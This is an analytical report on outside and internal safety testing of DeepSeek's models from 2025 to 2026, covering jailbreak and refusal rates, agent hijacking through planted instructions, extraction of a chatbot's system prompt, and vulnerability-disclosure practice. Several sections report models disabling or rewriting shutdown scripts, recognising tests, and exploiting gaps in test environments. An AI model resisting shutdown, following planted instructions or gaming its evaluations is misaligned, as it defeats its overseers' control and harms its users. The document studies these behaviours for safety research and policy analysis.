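The coordination they do describe was among privacy regulators. On 12 February the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general. Even if governments had agreed in Paris on a rule for publishing safety tests, it would have come too late for seven of the nine security firms, which had published by 31 January.

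## Later tests of DeepSeek's models, September 2025 to December 2026

DeepSeek first published safety results for R1 in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. It added a long safety report to the R1 paper to accompany the version published in the journal *Nature*. The US government published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30. Over the next year, testers moved on to DeepSeek's newer models, and some also began to measure how a model behaves when it works through a long task on its own.

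### DeepSeek's own figures

*DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with and without the external filter of DeepSeek's hosted service, a comparison none of the early testers had made. DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects, from terrorism to academic honesty, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of GPT-4o classed each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. On a sample of answers, its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time.

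The researchers also collected 2,232 jailbreak texts and combined them at random with the questions. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers. The other companies' models kept whatever filters their services used.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, plain | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
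| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |

The columns for unsafe answers and refusals are easy to confuse because R1's highest figures in the two are close. Under jailbreak, 85.9% of R1's answers were unsafe without the filter. With it, 4.3% were unsafe and 87.3% were refusals. The filter let through fewer unsafe answers under jailbreak than on plain questions, possibly because a jailbreak text is more likely to contain a word on DeepSeek's keyword list.

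DeepSeek concluded that R1 without its filter was about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. That is roughly right for plain questions, where 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 22.0% of GPT-4o's. Under jailbreak, R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o, although OpenAI's filters protected GPT-4o and R1 had no filter.

V3 is a fairer comparison, because DeepSeek built both models on the same base and tested both without the filter. V3's rate under jailbreak was 36.4%, about 50 points below R1's. The university teams had found no good evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than V3, but DeepSeek's own table now provided some. However, DeepSeek had rewritten the judge's instructions for the jailbreak test to make it look harder for manipulation, which may have raised every model's rate. And if the judge also read R1's visible reasoning, R1 had more text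 in which to fail than V3, which writes no visible reasoning. Neither seems likely to explain a 50-point gap, but Zhou's and Ying's teams had used other jailbreaks and found R1 safer than V3.

Including the reasoning in the assessment lowered R1's score on HarmBench, one of six public collections that DeepSeek also used. Without the filter, R1 handled only 35% of HarmBench requests safely. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored the answer alone, the figure rose to 58%. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor result to copyright, since R1 readily wrote out song lyrics. Copyright can explain only part of the result. If DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, R1 failed about 260 of them. Only 100 of the 400 concern copyright, so at least about 160 of the failures must have been on other requests.

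This weakness barely shows in DeepSeek's average across the six collections, which is 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. The difference between the two averages comes entirely from the HarmBench score, because DeepSeek listed a single figure for each of the other five collections.

DeepSeek's researchers also wrote that R1 did exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, 6.6% of its answers to these questions were unsafe, a lower rate than for any other company's model in the test. Without the filter, which the downloadable version lacks, the rate was 28.9%, the worst in the test.

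For a further test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so a model that refused every question would score 80% of the possible points. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3%. But with the filter, R1 refused 27.3% of plain questions, about five times as many as without it.

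### The American government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared the three models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, it was the fullest comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models that any government agency had published.

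CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, which CAISI found the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and passed on login details. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those based on leading American models. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the American rate must have been about 8% or lower, which makes the multiple unreliable in the same way as Enkrypt AI's ratios.

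Filters may account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%. In the safety tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese company's model, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, but it reached the American models through their usual services with the developers' filters switched on. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the 94% was measured without filters and the 8% with them. In DeepSeek's own table, adding a filter was enough to lower R1's figure from 85.9% to 4.3%.

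CAISI aimed to match what people get when they run downloaded weights, so the 94% figure may be far too high for DeepSeek's app. NIST gave only a combined figure for the American models. A separate result for gpt-oss would have helped, because its weights are also public and anyone can run it without OpenAI's filters.

### Mandate and critics

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The announcement opened with a statement by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, told Axios he hoped the report would win support for the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, which had been before Congress since February.

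Eric Hartford, who makes AI models himself, objected to this framing. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* pointed out that CAISI's report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models, and argued that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. HiddenLayer had also found nothing overtly malicious in DeepSeek's files in January. Hartford is right to distinguish a model that is easy to attack from one built to attack its users, a distinction the word "adversary" blurs. But an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email to give away passwords endangers its owner, even if its developer meant no harm.

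CAISI's choice of models can also be criticized. Three of the four American models were closed, and CAISI included no Llama model, although Meta's largest had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Because the American models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, readers could not tell whether the weak refusals were typical of Chinese models, open-weight models or just DeepSeek's. R1 was also about seven months older than GPT-5, although V3.1 was not.

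None of this casts much doubt on the 94%. DeepSeek, which had no reason to make its own model look bad, had just published a rate of 85.9% for the original R1. The political mandate is a better reason to question the announcement's emphasis, since it led with American superiority and gave as much space to comparing costs as to the jailbreaks.

In 2025, CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for a similar level of performance. By the following spring, however, DeepSeek's newest model was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

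The evaluation also covered the spread of DeepSeek's models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumbered those from the major American providers combined. A modified copy may have stronger or weaker refusals than the original, and testing the original cannot show which.

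### DeepSeek V4 Pro and its rivals

CAISI later tested models from other Chinese developers. In December 2025 it published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The evaluation repeated the earlier test of political bias with more questions, so CAISI (2025) warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with DeepSeek's.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's models again in April 2026, when it evaluated the new open-weight model V4 Pro. This time it measured ability and cost, and the published results include no refusal tests. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own benchmarks had indicated a gap of about two months.

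CAISI's estimate comes from a statistical method that psychologists use for exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

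V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on graduate-level science questions. It did much worse than GPT-5.5 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, scoring 44% against 78%. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, but CAISI had fixed its own before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

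V4 Pro's ability limits what an attacker could get from it after defeating its refusals. In May 2026 Pelrine reported for FAR.AI that V4 Pro, tested through DeepSeek's own API, refused every harmful request made directly, but that its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests in every subject area.

In July, CAISI published refusal results in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It tested the model's safeguards alongside those of DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. All three ran without filters, so filters cannot explain the differences between them, though they might explain differences in the comparisons with American services.

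CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese models it had tested. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about computer attacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks it tried. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. Evidently, a model with published weights can have stronger refusals than DeepSeek's models.

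CAISI also scored how much relevant detail each answer contained and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. Souly and colleagues had seen a similar loss of quality in 2024. Like the biological tests of early 2025, the biology test measured willingness and detail but not accuracy. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing software attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

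All these results are lower bounds on what an attacker could do, because CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place.

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre has since drafted guidance on evaluating uplift, which none of its published tests of DeepSeek had measured, and is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

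### Shutdown tests by a Chinese group

Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. DeepSeek had released it on 17 October, and developers used it more than any other model on the platform OpenRouter in the following week. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) called Fangcun's report an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing the safety controls of a Chinese model. Fangcun said it had used the public API and had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

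Unlike most earlier tests, its 34 evaluations checked whether the model exceeds its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people when a user gives it an ordinary job.

When warned of an imminent shutdown, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

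The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of this behaviour. Fangcun's researchers thought that the model's "drive to finish the job" could override caution when work stalled or the only signal was a bare warning. That is less worrying than a model determined to survive, but people who deploy agents will not always think to add the instruction. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those for blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize when it was being tested, so it could behave differently in normal use.

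The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, beginning almost two weeks before the model's release. Without special access, Fangcun must have spent that time on something other than the finished model, perhaps the older versions it used for comparison.

### The assessment that DeepSeek commissioned

In November 2026 DeepSeek was the subject of an outside assessment that it had paid for. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers an updated V4 Pro and compares it with the April version, the rival Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia AI is a safety organization that runs a platform for monitoring the risks of leading models in China.

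DeepSeek and Concordia AI agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms rule out the most direct ways a client could change a report, but an assessor still has an interest in further work, and DeepSeek chose whom to hire. Fangcun had no such tie to DeepSeek, so its results are a useful check on Concordia AI's.

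Concordia AI tested the new model in five areas of risk and found it less capable of serious harm in all five than both the best closed models and the best open-weight models.

| Area | Main finding on the new V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Computer attacks | Can help users find and exploit weaknesses, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences |
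| Chemistry | Substantial knowledge, but below the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often, but still clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in some tests |

Stan (2026) headlined the article *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, but Concordia AI's main worries about misuse were cyberattacks and biology.

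The assessment included tests with and without guardrails, which are added protections such as external filters. The new V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% may be close to Fangcun's 39% only by coincidence, because the models differed and the test conditions probably did too. A guardrail can lower the count by stopping an exchange, without changing what the model would otherwise have done.

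Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If the losses were measured without guardrails, the guardrails recovered less than half of the loss in the area where they helped least, leaving the score there at least 20 points lower than without an attack. Concordia AI rated the model with guardrails at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

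These guardrails were less effective than the filter in DeepSeek's 2025 table, which had brought R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreak below its normal rate. The attacks may explain the difference. DeepSeek had attached ready-made texts to its questions, and a defence that recognizes such texts can fail against an attacker who adjusts to each reply. FAR.AI's results also suggest this, since its testers used DeepSeek's hosted interface too.

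Concordia AI tested V4 Pro only by sending it requests and reading the replies. Its results without guardrails therefore apply to the model as DeepSeek published it, not to a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing.

Concordia AI also searched its logs for signs that the results were misleading. On some standard benchmarks, including one about shutdowns, the model often showed that it knew it was being tested. The 40% could be too low if this made the model behave better, or too high if the model treated the situation as a game. The model also tended to search for answers or exploit gaps in the test environment instead of solving the problem. That could inflate its ability scores, although Concordia AI found few cases of an actual shortcut.

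### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from advanced models. The policy covers computer attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quoted DeepSeek describing the policy as an internal framework for assessing its own models.

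In the document, DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights. But the weights now need their own approval, separate from the one for the website and the programming interface, as ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The rules for that approval depend on how a new model compares with existing ones in each area of risk. The table follows 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable.

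| Tier | The new model's ability in an area of risk | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that developers keep on their own services | Further analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
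| L3 | Equal to or above those leading models | Committee approval, and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards work. It tests tendencies as well as abilities because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

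Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it must also test the model without the safeguards of its hosted service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says these tests are meant to reflect how other people could run the model. If this rule had applied in January 2025, DeepSeek would have had to test R1 without its filter before anyone could download it. DeepSeek published its only such results for R1 eight months after the release.

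The rule covers only people who run the weights unchanged. Neither 刘 nor TechNode describes a test of an altered version, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors, so the tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose DeepSeek judged ability in computer attacks by one of CAISI's benchmarks, and its new model scored 28%. GLM-5.2 scored about 21% on that benchmark. With GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek's model would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. CAISI found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on the same benchmark. Once any company published the weights of a model at that level, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1.

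A sensible argument for this is that a weaker model adds little for an attacker if a more capable one is already free to download. But when several developers apply the same logic, each release loosens the rules for the others, and the total risk can keep rising even though each step looks small. The argument also assumes that the weaker model isn't much easier to misuse. Concordia AI warned that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities does not necessarily pose less risk once it is in use.

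The new V4 Pro, for example, ranked below the best open-weight models in every area Concordia AI tested. Those results would put it in L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish its weights without a committee vote, even though jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by 40 to 65 points. Only the ordinary safety assessment could stop publication, and DeepSeek decides what counts as passing.

The committee has at least seven members, from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubted whether AI companies would keep such promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. DeepSeek's new policy takes its categories of red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek also paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro.

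## Who warned DeepSeek first, what was held back, and what difference it made

In early 2025, outsiders were testing DeepSeek's products without asking the company, whereas in 2026 it chose who would assess V4 Pro. Security researchers who find a flaw customarily tell the developer first and publish only after the developer has had a chance to fix it. A few of the people who examined DeepSeek did this.

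The earliest known warning came before R1's release. In November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview called R1-Lite, and within about two weeks a researcher named Johann found a flaw in the chat website that could let an attacker take over another user's account. According to *DeepSeek AI*, his post on the blog Embrace the Red, he could find no channel for security reports, so he used the app's general contact form. They exchanged a few messages, and DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later. Johann then published the complete attack, which no longer worked on the site.

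### The open database

In January 2025 Wiz, an Israeli cloud security firm, examined DeepSeek's publicly visible systems. Most of the 30 or so web addresses it found seemed harmless, but within minutes its researchers also found a database with no password. It held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, which included users' chats in readable form and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. Anyone who found the database could take full control of it and perhaps get further into the company's systems. Nir Ohfeld, Wiz's head of vulnerability research, said that finding this kind of exposure usually took hours of scanning, but this one was "at the front door", according to Engadget's *Security researchers found a big hole in DeepSeek's security*.

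Wiz's researchers only listed what the database contained, to avoid intruding further on users' privacy. DeepSeek reportedly had no public relations staff, and Wiz knew no one there. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, the researchers wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find. Nobody replied, but the database was closed half an hour later.

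Other accounts of the timing are less precise, but all are compatible with half an hour. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, said "less than an hour", as quoted by Satter in the Reuters report *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* gives "within hours", and Wiz's own post of 29 January gives only "promptly".

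DeepSeek never answered Wiz's message, so the timing is the only evidence that the message caused the repair, but it is good evidence. The three weeks after 6 January contain about 1,000 half-hours, so a repair at a random moment would be very unlikely to fall in the half-hour right after Wiz wrote. But DeepSeek's engineers were probably more alert than usual and might have been checking their systems anyway, because that week the company reported a "large-scale malicious attack" and paused new sign-ups (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*).

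Closing the database could not undo any copying that had already happened. Engadget reported no evidence that anyone else had found the database, but Wiz thought others probably had because it was so easy to find.

### The chatbot's hidden instructions

Wallarm, a firm that protects programming interfaces, found a jailbreak that made DeepSeek's chatbot print what looked like its entire system prompt, the hidden instructions that a hosted service usually places before each conversation. The chatbot refused to reveal them when asked directly. Wallarm told DeepSeek about the flaw and later wrote that DeepSeek had fixed it. SC Media also reported the fix, but its only source was Wallarm.

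Wallarm published the full system prompt but withheld its exact method, citing responsible disclosure rules. This was sensible, because others could have adapted the method to other chatbots, while the prompt consists mostly of instructions to be honest, polite and clear, and would help no one do harm. Wallarm was less careful in interpreting the prompt. It asked GPT-4o to compare it with OpenAI's own, and GPT-4o's output described DeepSeek's as emphasizing neutrality "to the point of censorship". The prompt contains nothing on politics except an instruction to stay neutral on controversial topics.

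The text may not have been DeepSeek's real system prompt, because a model pressed to reveal hidden instructions can make them up. DeepSeek raised this objection to a different report a few months later. In April 2025 CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of security flaws to the companies affected, published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the second affected seven.

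The notice includes DeepSeek's written reply, a rare statement from the company about an outside finding. DeepSeek thanked the centre and said that the "system prompt" in the example was a hallucination, so nothing had leaked. It called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The notice's text names DeepSeek among the affected companies, but the attached data list its products as not affected by the first jailbreak. CERT/CC said that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks but did not name them, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was one of them.

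Wallarm also reported that the jailbroken chatbot referred to OpenAI's models, and presented this as a possible sign that DeepSeek had used them in training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as writing that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The chatbot could have picked up the references from those pages without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

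### What the other testers told DeepSeek, and what they printed

The table compares these four cases with the main tests of how DeepSeek's models handle harmful requests. "Not stated" means the information is missing from the published account. A tester may still have written to DeepSeek privately.

| Tester | Subject | Prior notice | What it published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johann, late 2024 | Chat website | Yes, repaired a day later | The complete attack, after the repair | Not stated |
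| Wiz, January 2025 | Open database | Yes, closed soon after | The database's address and the types of data in it | Made no intrusive queries |
| Wallarm, early 2025 | Hosted chatbot | Yes, repaired according to Wallarm | The supposed system prompt | The exact method |
| Two researchers through CERT/CC, April 2025 | Chatbots of up to eight companies | Yes, DeepSeek replied in writing | A general description of both jailbreaks | The exact wording |
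| KELA, January 2025 | R1 in the chat interface | Not stated | Requests and screenshots of answers | Not stated |
| Unit 42, January 2025 | A distilled model | Not stated | Screenshots of its attempts | Parts of the screenshots |
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | Not stated | Success rates on requests from a public collection | Not stated |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | A DeepSeek model | Not stated | A spoken summary | Questions, answers and scores |
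| FAR.AI, February 2025 | R1 and a distilled model | Not stated | Rates, training settings and some jailbreak wording | Hazardous details in a sample answer |
| FAR.AI, May 2026 | V4 Pro through DeepSeek's programming interface | Not stated | Rates and a general description of three attacks | The exact wording |

The four known warnings to DeepSeek all concerned its own website, database or chatbot. No one is known to have contacted DeepSeek first about the tests that made R1 famous for weak refusals.

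The testers also disagreed about what was safe to publish. KELA showed prompts on criminal subjects and parts of R1's answers, including code. Unit 42 redacted some text in its screenshots. In its February 2025 report, *Illusory Safety*, FAR.AI redacted the hazardous parts of an answer and offered to demonstrate the altered R1 to researchers and journalists on request. This let outsiders check the finding without a public release of the altered model, though FAR.AI had to decide whom to trust. The university teams mostly released their material to anyone who wanted it.

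DeepSeek had done little to invite warnings. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI developers on openness, found a "report a vulnerability" button on DeepSeek's website that led to an email address, but no description of what would happen after a report and no reward for finding flaws. DeepSeek's terms also banned probing its systems for weaknesses without permission, so a researcher who reported a flaw might be admitting to a breach. Stanford CRFM gave the company no points for any of this.

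The problem goes beyond DeepSeek. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao (2025) compared AI companies' reporting policies with 1,130 incidents and 359 academic publications, and found that their reward schemes lagged behind both.

### Why a warning could not repair R1

Warning a developer before publication works when the developer controls every copy of the faulty system. There was only one database, so when DeepSeek closed it, it was closed to everyone. The researchers lost almost nothing by waiting, and if they had published first, any reader could have accessed the database.

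DeepSeek can block a particular jailbreak for all users of its hosted chatbot at once by changing the filter, the system prompt or the model, but users can then try any of the many other wordings that might work. DeepSeek's reply to CERT/CC reflects this by promising gradual improvement and no specific repair. Warning only one company also leaves others exposed if the same wording works on their chatbots, so a body like CERT/CC is useful.

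Prior notice could do very little about the weights people had already downloaded. By the time KELA published, people had been copying R1 for a week. If KELA had written to DeepSeek on 27 January and waited 90 days, and DeepSeek had used the time to train a version with strong refusals, anyone who wanted a model that would answer harmful requests would have kept the January files. The new version would have protected people who didn't want to misuse it, such as a company running a customer service chatbot that strangers might try to jailbreak.

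These companies had the most to gain from a delay, but a private message to DeepSeek would not have reached them. NVIDIA was running R1 on its own computers, and DeepSeek had no list of everyone else doing the same. The companies could not add a filter until they knew the model needed one, and they all learned that at once when the test results were published.

A warning could have changed the weights only if it had come before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Stanford CRFM found no sign that DeepSeek had let any outside group test the model before then, so outsiders had no chance to warn it.

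FAR.AI has since adopted a rule that fits these differences. According to Pelrine, it tells developers about flaws they can patch and shares those that are unpatched or unpatchable with the wider community. The rule is hard to apply. In its own test of V4 Pro, FAR.AI reached the model through DeepSeek's API, where DeepSeek could have added a filter, but the same weaknesses also affected weights that nobody could recall. Pelrine's report does not mention whether FAR.AI told DeepSeek first.

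### Whether withholding more would have reduced harm

The main argument for withholding a jailbreak is that, once published, it keeps working on the released weights permanently. A published example also saves people who want to misuse a model from having to experiment, and a report that an old jailbreak works on a new model helps them choose which model to use.

Some of KELA's methods had been public for over two years, so leaving them out of its report would not have hidden them from anyone who had followed the subject. Tests like Cisco's were also cheap to repeat, at less than $50.

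Pelrine's report gives a rough idea of how much time a published jailbreak saves. One of FAR.AI's three attacks on V4 Pro reused a jailbreak from social media and took about 15 minutes. The testers devised the other two themselves, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, and all three worked almost every time. If nobody had published the first one, an attacker as able as these testers would have needed another 30 to 135 minutes. Withholding it would have worked mainly against casual misuse. The delay would not stop anyone planning a serious crime, but it might discourage someone acting on impulse, and someone with less skill might need far longer or give up.

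DeepSeek gave users no warning until its safety report of September 2025. Before then, a company that wanted to know whether R1 needed an extra filter had to rely on outside tests.

Users can be warned without seeing a harmful answer. Cisco's 100% and Qualys' 58% failure rates were enough to warn companies without showing anyone what R1 had written. KELA published sample answers but no count of how often R1 had refused. Its readers would have learned more from a count, which would also have been less useful to a misuser. The security firms could have left out most of their screenshots without weakening the warning. Researchers who want to check whether a judge scored the answers correctly do need to see them, but FAR.AI's offer of access on request meets that need better than general publication.

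The published material probably did little damage in early 2025. Unit 42 thought that much of what the model it tested produced was already easy to find online, and Anthropic told the US government that R1 lacked dangerous abilities of its own. Similar screenshots from a much more capable model could do more harm.

### Signs of misuse

No known case of serious harm involved both R1's downloaded weights and a jailbreak from one of these reports. But such use could go undetected, because people can run the weights on their own hardware, where neither DeepSeek nor anyone else sees what they ask. On 30 January 2025, administrators of the US House of Representatives warned staff that criminals were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software. The published tests are very unlikely to have caused this, because only KELA's report was more than a day old at the time.

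The best-documented case of misuse involves a later model. In 2026 Unit 42 described a hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who had set up a DeepSeek model as an agent to find vulnerable computers and break into them. Unit 42 found out because the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet. The agent had searched for targets, changed its plan when an attack failed and tried again without human help, but none of its attacks succeeded. The hacker, working manually, took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

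This hacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could in principle have noticed and closed the account. OpenAI's systems refused requests that broke its rules, and the company had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign when Unit 42 got in touch. Unit 42 does not mention any action by DeepSeek or any message to DeepSeek.

The hacker's agent software came with a tool for jailbreaking, so published jailbreaks can end up packaged for others to use, although Unit 42 did not establish that the hacker needed the tool with DeepSeek. Unit 42 thought the hacker probably chose DeepSeek because its safety controls were minimal. If so, a reputation for weak refusals attracts people who want to misuse a model, and the published tests helped to create that reputation. But convenience could explain the choice just as well, because the hacker was in China, where DeepSeek's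 service was directly available, and reached the American models only through a third party's relay. Anyone who tried several models would also soon have discovered which refused least, even without the published tests.

### Whether the findings changed DeepSeek's practice

Any benefit from publication should show up in what users or DeepSeek did afterwards. Downloads kept climbing after the warnings, and V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That was about a quarter more than the American open-weight model that CAISI used for comparison. Some of these users may have read the warnings and added filters, which would be a benefit, but nobody has measured how many did.

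DeepSeek changed its practice in several steps, each after outsiders had published criticism. The timing does not show that the criticism caused the changes.

DeepSeek's first step was its safety report of September 2025. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' risks, and described the publication as a shift toward openness. The outside tests may have prompted the report, and so may the journal, since reviewers can ask for results that a first version left out.

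DeepSeek's policies then seemed to get worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on how they manage risk, gave DeepSeek an F overall, down from a D the previous winter. It also gave the company Fs for its risk assessment and safety framework. Stricter grading may explain part of the drop, because OpenAI, Z.ai and xAI also received lower grades than before.

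The evidence from DeepSeek's later models is mixed. V4 Pro refused every plainly worded harmful request in FAR.AI's May 2026 test, while R1 had fallen far short of that in earlier tests. But the jailbreak that FAR.AI took from social media, written for the earlier V3.2, worked on V4 Pro unchanged. If public exposure reliably led DeepSeek to fix weaknesses, this jailbreak should have been among the first it blocked, though anyone who knew of it may not have reported it to the company. The episode also supports the argument for withholding, because the published wording still worked on a later model than the one it was written for.

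According to AsiaOne, outside testers in October 2026 found stronger safety controls in V4.1 Flash than in earlier versions, although gaps remained. DeepSeek has not explained the improvement. It could have come from outside criticism, from better training in general, or from customer demand for agents that follow instructions.

The policy on systemic risk followed on 3 December. ChinaTechNews pointed out that it appeared roughly a week after Concordia AI's report on V4 Pro's shutdown tests. DeepSeek had probably started work well before the report, since it had to write the policy, set up a committee and define three tiers of models. It had also paid for Concordia AI's assessment, so it is more likely that both came from an earlier decision to take these risks more seriously.

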